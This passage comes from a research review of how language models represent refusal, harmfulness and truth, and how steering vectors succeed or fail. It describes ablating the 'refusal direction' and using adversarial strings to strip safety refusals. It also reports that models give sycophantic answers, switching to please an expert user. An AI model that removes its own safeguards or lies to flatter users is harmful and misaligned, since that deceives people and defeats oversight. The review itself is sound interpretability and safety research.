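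Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. The change on harmful prompts minus the change on harmless prompts equals the trained model's difference of means minus the original model's. If the original model's difference is small, or points the same way, the result will resemble the refusal direction whatever training did. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work in which models without chat training already refused a substantial share of requests, suggesting that training may strengthen existing refusal rather than create it.

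### One direction is enough, but others work too

"A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that it is the only one that does. Arditi and colleagues' experiments support only the first claim. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search for other directions that could both increase and decrease refusal without otherwise changing answers to harmless prompts.

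They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination of a few perpendicular basis vectors with no negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model it tested, although the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added.

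Ablating one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. The activation's score on the other direction does not change at that layer, but later layers compute on the altered activation and may add less of that direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference of means or a second refusal direction perpendicular to it weakened the other in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer.

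Several directions approximately passed this test and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each additional direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than ablating the difference of means alone. This is decent evidence for more than one mechanism, but optimisation can find directions that change a model's output even if the model seldom uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing only the input text could suppress one of their independent directions, and that these changes defeated refusal 36% of the time. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction toward the same example answers, which may have kept them from finding more varied mechanisms.

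Using more directions doesn't necessarily give more control. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was nearly as effective as five at both causing and suppressing refusals of harmful requests. Different extraction methods gave different single directions with comparable effects. These results are compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' cones, since any one of several directions can be enough to control refusal.

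Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared the difference of means with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. Together, the removed directions hold most of the linearly readable information about the label. Rocchetti and Ferrara used them in two ways on five open chat models. Nullspace projection removes all of these directions from the activation, while counterfactual flipping reverses the activation's position along them, much like the reflections that Mallen and colleagues applied to the quirky models.

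Flipping suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference of means. Nullspace projection was consistently weaker, even though it removes several directions rather than one. It moved harmful prompts to a region between the harmful and harmless groups, while flipping moved them into the harmless group. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the model represents the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A simpler possibility is that few ordinary prompts fall between the groups, so the model's behaviour there is hard to predict. Either way, removing more of the information a classifier can use did not give more control over refusal. Flipping along only the leading directions kept most of the effect and barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, so INLP does offer a way to adjust the intervention.

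*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds a clearer gap between detecting refusal and controlling it. It compares six candidate directions for refusal to answer factual questions in one small model. Those extracted from labelled activations, including the difference of means and several probes, had cosines of 0.33–0.59 with each other. Two found through their effect on the output had a cosine of 0.64. Cosines between the two groups were only 0.09–0.27, though still well above the 0.02 expected by chance in 2,048 dimensions. One probe separated the classes as well as any other candidate but had the least effect on the model's behaviour.

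### Different reasons for refusing

Chat models also decline safe requests, such as questions that are too vague to answer, refer to an image the model can't see, or assume the model has a body. Joad and colleagues sorted refusals, including these, into 11 categories. Six covered safety, content policy or professional advice, two covered the model's limitations, two covered missing information, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 ordinary prompts.

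The directions were clearly different. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and the directions for limitations and missing information formed another.

The 11 directions nonetheless had very similar effects when added. The test set contained 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal, and the models initially refused half of each group. The table gives the range of results across the directions. Its last two columns come from a separate test, in which Joad and colleagues ablated directions and counted how many harmful prompts the model stopped refusing.

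| Model | Adding a direction: refusals of prompts that called for it | Adding a direction: refusals of benign prompts | Ablating one category's direction: refusals lost | Ablating a mixed direction: refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92–100% | 93–100% | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65–100% | 70–100% | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 50–97% | 47–100% | 1–74% | 87% |

The low figures for addition in Llama and Qwen all come from the category of incomplete requests. With every other direction, both models refused at least 85% of each group. Refusal rates this high would hide most differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues also added the directions at lower strengths and found that refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together in much the same way for every direction. The refusals differed in style. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced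 reminders that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

A little geometry shows how different directions can act as one control. Suppose every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5. They could then each consist of a shared unit vector c and a private unit vector sᵢ, perpendicular to c and to all the other private ones:

uᵢ = √0.5 · c + √0.5 · sᵢ

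Adding any of the 11 directions uᵢ to an activation increases its component along the shared direction c by the same amount, 0.71 times the length of the added vector. But if an activation lies along c, ablating one uᵢ removes only half of its component along c, and the remaining half may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging the 11 directions mostly cancels the parts they don't share, so ablating the average removes about 92% of the component along c.

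This is an idealisation, because the measured cosines vary, but it predicts the pattern in the table. The mixed direction, which Joad and colleagues extracted from prompts in all 11 categories, removed far more refusals than most single-category directions. They also found support for a shared component in sparse autoencoder features. A few features were active across all the categories of refusal, and many more were specific to particular topics or styles.

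The exact ablation figures call for some caution because two of Joad and colleagues' results fit poorly together. Ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on the safety-related sets but left refusal rates of about 0.3–0.5 on the sets unrelated to safety. In the pooled test, however, ablating the main safety direction removed only 2–14% of refusals.

Wang and colleagues found that even five directions could not reliably control refusal when the prompt told models to decline every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission and fusion. The comparison with safety refusals is not quite fair, because they extracted the directions for safety refusals from prompts but those for instructed refusals from complete refusing and helpful answers. Still, it isn't surprising that a model can refuse on instruction through a different mechanism from the one it learned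 in safety training.

The question is more complicated for models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering against refusal worked less well when the model's written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it under steering. Reasoning written under steering also affected the final answer after the steering stopped. The model's earlier text is part of its input, so a decision to refuse can persist there even when an intervention changes the activations. The 2024 experiments used models that answered directly, so they could not have revealed this.

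### Does the direction track grammar instead of danger?

One critic has argued that the refusal direction mainly detects whether a sentence is a command. The evidence is an experiment on nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 matched sets of four sentences. Each set covers every combination of register (command or statement) and content (harmful or neutral). One set contains a request for a bomb-making tutorial, the same request about a candle, and a descriptive sentence about each object.

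The critic scored all 80 sentences along a direction meant to separate refusal from compliance, and measured the influence of each factor by partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

Here SS_effect is the variation in scores due to one factor, and SS_error is the variation that neither factor nor their interaction explains. Partial eta squared averaged 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. Register had a significant effect in all nine models, and content in five of them. In 77% of the comparisons, the neutral sentence scored higher than the harmful one.

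The critic tested a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found, so this result is not a serious problem for their work. The critic started from 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged the activations over all the tokens in each phrase, and took the first principal component of the differences. Arditi and colleagues used activations from the end of a user's instruction, just before the model answers, and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

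The first principal component is the direction along which data vary most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, and when the data are differences within pairs, that average is the difference of means. Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which is what all three have in common. Subtracting it leaves (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, −2), so the first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the difference of means. If the critic's analysis used this standard step, it removed the consistent difference between refusal and compliance phrases.

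The same problem would affect a follow-up experiment, in which the critic extracted a new direction from pairs of commands that differed only in whether their content was harmful. This direction responded even less to content (0.006) and about as strongly to register (0.613), so the critic concluded that no single direction captures harmful content. But a low score for content would be expected if the analysis had already subtracted the average difference between harmful and neutral commands.

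The two factors also differ in how much of a sentence they change. Switching from a harmful to a neutral command replaces a word or two, while switching from a command to a statement rewrites most of the sentence, so averaging over all tokens gives the second change more weight. The higher scores for neutral sentences are also hard to interpret, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and a direction pointing toward compliance should score "candle" above "bomb".

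Several of the nine models had no chat training and rarely refuse anything, yet they ranked harmful requests almost identically to the chat models. That suggests the critic's direction measures a general property of text, quite possibly register, rather than whatever makes a chat model refuse. Grammar is also unlikely to explain the 2024 direction, because both of Arditi and colleagues' groups contained only instructions. The critic didn't steer or ablate anything, so the experiment can't show why the 2024 direction changes behaviour.

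The harmful and harmless instructions from 2024 were not minimal pairs, since they differed in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. The resulting direction probably includes some of those differences, so a high score along it does not establish that a text is dangerous.

### Declining and recognising harm

Researchers can separate refusal from harmfulness by studying cases where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined these cases at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that tell a chat model to begin its answer. At each point, they tested whether the model's activations in the mistaken cases were closer to those for harmful instructions it had refused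 or harmless ones it had accepted.

| Instruction | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Arditi and colleagues took their activations from the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, where refusal is easier to detect.

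This pattern alone doesn't prove that the model represents two things. A single representation of harm could change between the two tokens, with the later value determining whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a direction at each token and steered with each. Either direction could make models refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish the two, the researchers added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

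The result for the harmfulness direction is the stronger of the two. A push toward refusal would hardly make a model answer "Certainly", so the direction must have some other effect, most plausibly changing the model's judgement of harm. The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless instruction, but a push toward refusal might also produce it regardless of the model's judgement. A reply to a reader's related objection, on the discussion page for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reported that the steered outputs were mixed, with the model sometimes declining to answer at all.

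A 2024 experiment also suggests that the refusal direction represents declining. Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B harmful instructions with an added string of text known to defeat refusal. Scores along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length left them high. The requests were still as harmful, but the model would no longer refuse them. This test covered only one model and one string, and it can't rule out that the string also disrupted the model's recognition of harm.

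Llama 2's standard system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content. With the refusal direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests when it had that prompt and 62.9% when it didn't. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the model could still follow instructions, including the instruction to avoid harm. To do so, it would need a way of recognising harmful requests that still works without the refusal direction.

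The yoga example doesn't necessarily show that the direction represents danger. Refusals in chat training often cite danger, so a model steered into refusing may produce that explanation whether or not it represents the request as dangerous.

The evidence therefore supports a direction for declining requests much better than a direction for harm. The distinction matters for monitoring because a request that gets past a model's refusals may score low on the refusal direction while the model still represents it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations that group by harm. In a Qwen2 model, it identified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also remained detectable after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. *HARC*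 (2026) builds on this separation by training models to link their harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly, so that attacks can't suppress refusal as easily.

The evidence for a single harm direction is weaker than the evidence for a single refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. This may be because harms such as fraud and violence have little in common except that people object to them, while a model can decline both with the same sentence. Joad and colleagues did find varied refusal directions, but that doesn't contradict this result, since much of the variation came from refusals unrelated to safety.

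## Why can some behaviours be steered and others not?

Abstractness is a poor predictor of whether steering will work. In experiments that steered many behaviours with the same method, broad traits such as enthusiasm usually responded better than concrete requirements such as writing in capitals or using a particular word. A better predictor is whether the individual example pairs used to compute the steering direction give similar directions, although this too explains only part of the variation.

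### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average steering effect can hide large differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined those differences on 40 datasets, most of which test a model's attitudes or personality with two-option questions. One dataset, for instance, measures preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, with difference-of-means vectors, and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that matched the behaviour:

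m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues computed m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. Its slope is the steerability, which is positive if steering works as intended.

Steerability varied widely between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, steering toward the behaviour made the model less likely to choose the matching answer on almost half the questions. In some datasets, the questions formed two clusters, one that responded as intended and one that responded in reverse.

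The answer format accounted for some of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the matching answer was A or B (and, where relevant, Yes or No), so the vector should not have favoured either, but the models were still easier to steer toward one of them. Steering worked better when the matching answer was B on a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was A on a dataset about being a language model. Models' familiar tendency to prefer one letter does not explain this, because it would raise or lower m at every strength without changing the slope. The two format biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

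The differences in steerability between datasets are probably not specific to one model, because the rank correlation between Llama and Qwen was 0.77. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the datasets that had been more steerable tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, which limits its usefulness because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it doesn't already do.

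Nearly all of these datasets concern abstract attitudes, so abstractness can't explain why steering works on some of them and fails on others.

### When example pairs agree

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the model's activations. For each of 36 of these datasets, they extracted a steering vector from Llama-2-7B using 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

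The two texts in each pair share a question and differ only in the answer at the end. Subtracting their activations gives one difference per pair, Δᵢ, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Directional agreement measures how well the average represents the individual pairs:

agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, s)

Suppose three pairs each have a difference vector of length 5. In the first column below, the vectors point in similar directions, and in the second, the third vector is reversed.

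| | Agreeing pairs | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−5, 0) |
| Steering vector | (4.33, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosines with the vector | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, −1 |
| Directional agreement | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Progress from negative to positive example | 69%, 69%, 87% | 16%, 16%, −20% |

The last row shows how far adding the vector moves each negative example toward its positive partner. When the pairs agree, the vector moves all three examples most of the way. When the pairs disagree, it barely moves two of them and moves the third away from its partner. Scaling up the vector would bring the first two closer to their partners but move the third even farther away.

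Disagreement also shortens the vector, because opposing differences cancel. If all the differences have the same length, directional agreement equals the vector's length divided by that length, which is 1/5 in the second column. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the paper, reports these lengths for the 36 datasets. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were typically about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so agreement was below about 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, the differences from two random pairs would have an average cosine of only about 0.25.

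Across the datasets, higher agreement correlated with higher steerability, a larger average effect and fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and all three correlations were statistically significant. Part of the correlation with effect size arises because Braun added each vector without rescaling it, so datasets with less agreement were also steered with shorter vectors. The correlation with wrong-way questions is better evidence because it depends only on the sign of the effect.

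The second predictor was how well positive and negative activations separated along the difference-of-means line. When Braun projected them onto this line, they formed two distinct groups in the most steerable datasets but overlapped in the least steerable ones. Braun measured this separation by d′, which also correlated significantly with all three measures of steering.

When Braun projected the activations onto LDA and logistic regression directions instead, even the least steerable datasets showed little or no overlap. But Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. The result therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours cleanly along some other direction.

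Braun's comparison of prompts suggests that agreement alone is not enough for reliable steering. The seven prompt formats used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No format clearly steered better than the others, and each one shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29–43% of questions.

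Some formats with instructions made the pairs agree far more closely. A vector from only ten pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all the data, yet these vectors were no more reliable. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same two opposing instructions, so the differences shared whatever the instructions added, whether or not it affects how the model chooses an answer. The test questions came without instructions, which may also have put these vectors at a disadvantage. Agreement still seems useful for predicting which behaviours can be steered under a fixed format, but making the pairs agree doesn't necessarily make a behaviour steerable. Braun also cautions that the evidence is correlational.

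### Are concrete behaviours easier?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested abstractness more directly. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours in five categories, which they ranked from concrete to abstract: style cues, stock characters such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they took the difference of means from 200 examples at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering with prompting the same model to show the behaviour.

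| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style cues, the most concrete category, gave mixed results. Steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Personality traits, which ranked in the middle for concreteness, had the highest score.

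Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make the model more anxious or agreeable, but a convincing imitation of Marie Curie also requires facts about her life. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the low scores for public figures better than abstractness does, since a public figure is a particular person. In their ranking, Bas and Novak treat the amount of detail a behaviour requires as a kind of abstractness.

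Steering and prompting nearly tied on misaligned behaviours, but prompting scored almost 20 points lower there than in the other categories, presumably because chat models resist instructions to deceive or manipulate. Steering was therefore compared with a weaker baseline. The judge also scored only the text, so a high score for deception means only that the answers looked deceptive.

The steered answers were also much less coherent and relevant than the prompted ones. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question was 44.0 and about 80. Bas and Novak acknowledge that an AI judge may give high scores to caricature, and an off-topic answer can still get a high trait score. Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points on hallucination, but some of that gain could come from incoherent or irrelevant output.

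The order of the categories isn't settled either. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both comparisons. The experiment is good evidence against the rule that concrete behaviours are always easier to steer, but it used only one small model and one layer, so it is weak evidence for any particular alternative.

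Two later experiments also count against that rule. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided 150 concepts equally into low, middle and high levels of abstraction, such as using emojis (low), asking a clarifying question (middle) and answering as a caring peer (high). They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and counted an attempt as successful if the answer showed the concept and still addressed the prompt coherently. GPT-5-nano judged the answers, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600.

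Steering with the difference of means succeeded in 9–12% of attempts for low-level concepts, depending on the model, compared with 21–30% for middle-level and 20–27% for high-level concepts. These rates are low partly because they average over 45 steering strengths, many of them too weak or too strong. As strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell as the answers broke down. Fan and colleagues found that the levels ranked in the same order with probe directions, which did slightly better than the difference of means in two of the three models. This differs from the usual finding that the difference of means steers better, though an average over strengths depends heavily on the range the researchers chose.

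Emojis and caring peers differ in subject as well as in level of abstraction. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by setting the same target at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choice, and an exact one to include the word "self-authored". They tuned the steering strength on separate questions and had GPT-4.1 mini rate how well the answers met the target, how well they followed the instruction, and how fluent they were. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, for personality targets in Gemma 2 9B.

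| Method | Broad intent | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |

Steering with the difference of means worked slightly better than prompting for the broad target but had no effect on the exact one. Results were similar for sentiment and language style, and in two other models of about the same size. Xu and colleagues suggest that this pattern helps explain why prompting did so much better in AxBench, where many of the concepts were narrow.

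Results from the trained vector show that the difference of means causes part of the problem. The trained vector is also a single vector, but Xu and colleagues optimised it to make the model prefer answers with the target, and in Gemma it often produced the required word. In the other two models it scored only 0.71 and 0.86 on exact personality targets, so training doesn't fully solve the problem.

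Steering probably works poorly for exact requirements for two reasons. A model can satisfy a broad target, such as refusing or sounding cheerful, with many wordings, and a judge can give partial credit, whereas a required word is either there or not. Steering also applies the same push at every token, which makes it hard to get the model to produce something once and then stop. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a push toward emojis produces none if it is too weak, and an answer made almost entirely of emojis if it is too strong.

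### Does separation predict success?

Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). This does not necessarily contradict Braun's result, because the two studies measured different things.

Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the positive and negative averages, while Braun divided the gap by the spread within each group to get d′. For example, a behaviour with a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 8 would have a d′ of 0.5, while one with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a d′ of 2, despite its smaller raw gap. Bas and Novak's description is also ambiguous about whether they measured a gap between activations or a gap in how strongly the example texts express the trait, but neither version accounts for spread.

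The studies also defined success differently. Braun measured how much steering changed the model's preference between two answers. Bas and Novak measured the level of the trait in freely written text, so a trait that the model shows without steering can score well even if steering adds little. Their result is a good reason not to choose behaviours by the raw gap, but it isn't evidence against d′ or directional agreement, which they did not test.

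A raw gap can also be large because of noise. If δ is the true average difference and V is the total variance of the individual differences, a vector from n pairs has an expected squared length of

‖δ‖² + V/n

In a dataset where individual differences are typically four times as long as δ, V is about 15‖δ‖², so a vector from ten pairs would be about 1.6 times as long as δ. Adding pairs shortens the vector and makes its direction more accurate. Bas and Novak observed this pattern, finding that the raw gap shrank but steering improved as they added examples.

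Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, offer a better test of whether agreement matters outside multiple-choice questions. They steered freely written answers toward 20 concepts, such as apathy or describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept they wrote five pairs of opposing prompts and applied each pair to 100 questions. This let them separate disagreement between prompts from disagreement between questions, using a ratio they call granularity:

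granularity = average cosine within a question / average cosine overall

A granularity near 1 means the direction is about the same for every question. If agreement among the five prompt pairs is 0.6 on each question but the overall average is 0.3, granularity is 2. The direction must then change considerably from one question to the next, so no single vector can fit every question.

Higher granularity was associated with worse steering, even after a search over layers and strengths. It correlated at −0.46 with the best result found, accounting for about a fifth of the variation, and at 0.44 with the length of the search. This supports Braun's explanation in larger models and a more realistic setting, but leaves most of the differences between concepts unexplained.

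Some concepts look unsteerable only because they were tested at the wrong layer. Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer varied between concepts, so a test at one fixed layer can miss it. Searching only the 15 layers where the pairs agreed most reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, but noticeably worsened the result in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept. The choice of layer is less likely to explain the failures Tan and colleagues reported, because they searched every layer and found that the best one was much the same across datasets.

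In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) instead predicts steering success from how often the model's output layer gives the right answer when applied to activations from an earlier layer. Across 24 simple two-way tasks, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the steering effect, depending on the model. For a task about continents, accuracy reached 70%, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For tasks about odd and even numbers, accuracy stayed below 5% and steering did almost nothing.

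These correlations are much stronger than those for granularity, but the tasks make prediction easier. Each answer is a single token, so the predictor and the steering effect both depend on how directly the activations favour that token. When Billa compared less closely matched tasks, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not significant. Nadaf also found exceptions, in which steering succeeded without decoding.

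Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 of 32, so the apparent inability of steering to supply knowledge about public figures may come partly from steering too early in the model. Billa found that on factual tasks in Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer had little or no effect, while steering near the end of the model worked.

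## Do models have one direction for truth?

A model's activations for true and false short factual statements usually separate along one direction, and that direction also works on new topics. It mostly fails to detect other kinds of falsehood, such as a wrong answer given to please a user. A single probe trained on every kind tested so far can detect them all, but it may do so by combining several separate directions.

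### Simple statements and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark used "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. They left out answers to questions, insincere opinions, and false statements that a user had asked for. The statements in each of their main datasets follow one template, as in "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". They trained probes on one or two datasets and tested them on the rest. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

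Wording doesn't seem to explain this kind of transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports results for a classifier that used only the short word sequences in each statement, not model activations. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it labelled negated statements about Spanish words with 0.50 accuracy, which is chance. Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes reached 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test in the two larger models.

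Other probes handled negation worse. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains a small nonlinear network on activations. The resulting probe was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training data. Its accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing, on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

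Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation two very different probabilities that add up to one. These probes were 50–57% accurate, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that consistency can't single out truth, because other properties satisfy it too. For example, the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed and the probability that it is not both also add up to one.

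Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

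The difference of means is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Whether a direction from the first group works on the second depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the direction transfers to negated statements. If they are equally long, it classifies negated statements at chance, and if t_P is longer, it tends to label them backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better once the training data included negations. In Llama 3 8B, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G classified both kinds of statement accurately on topics left out of training, while t_P was right on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones.

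The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. By layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G accounted for more. Transfer changed in the same way. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on similar statements, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. In the middle layers, it worked on both.

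A truth direction from an early layer can be badly wrong in cases where one from a middle layer is right. This difference probably doesn't explain all the probe failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, since they used three of the last nine layers of an older 60-layer model.

### Harder statements

Even at a good layer, no single direction works for every kind of factual statement. Poulis and colleagues made the city statements harder by adding counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about the longer lists that the first probe missed. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three.

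The probe direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the probe directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to those found when the model saw the statement alone. At some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse when the question was added.

These experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions. A probe can't find a truth value that the model hasn't computed, so some of the probes' failures on long sums may be due to the models' poor arithmetic.

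### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built datasets for five kinds of truth, varying the kind instead of the difficulty.

| Kind of truth | Example of a true or ethical statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
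| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for the first four, about 1,200 of each kind, and the researchers removed bad ones by hand. They presented each claim as the model's reply to a request for a fact. For ethical truth they used 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each followed by a reply judging the action wrong or not wrong.

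They also built two datasets of what they call lying. For sycophantic lying, they recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked the questions again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case where the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

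The second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, starts with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user has asked for dishonesty, Ying and colleagues labelled false statements as honest and true statements as lies.

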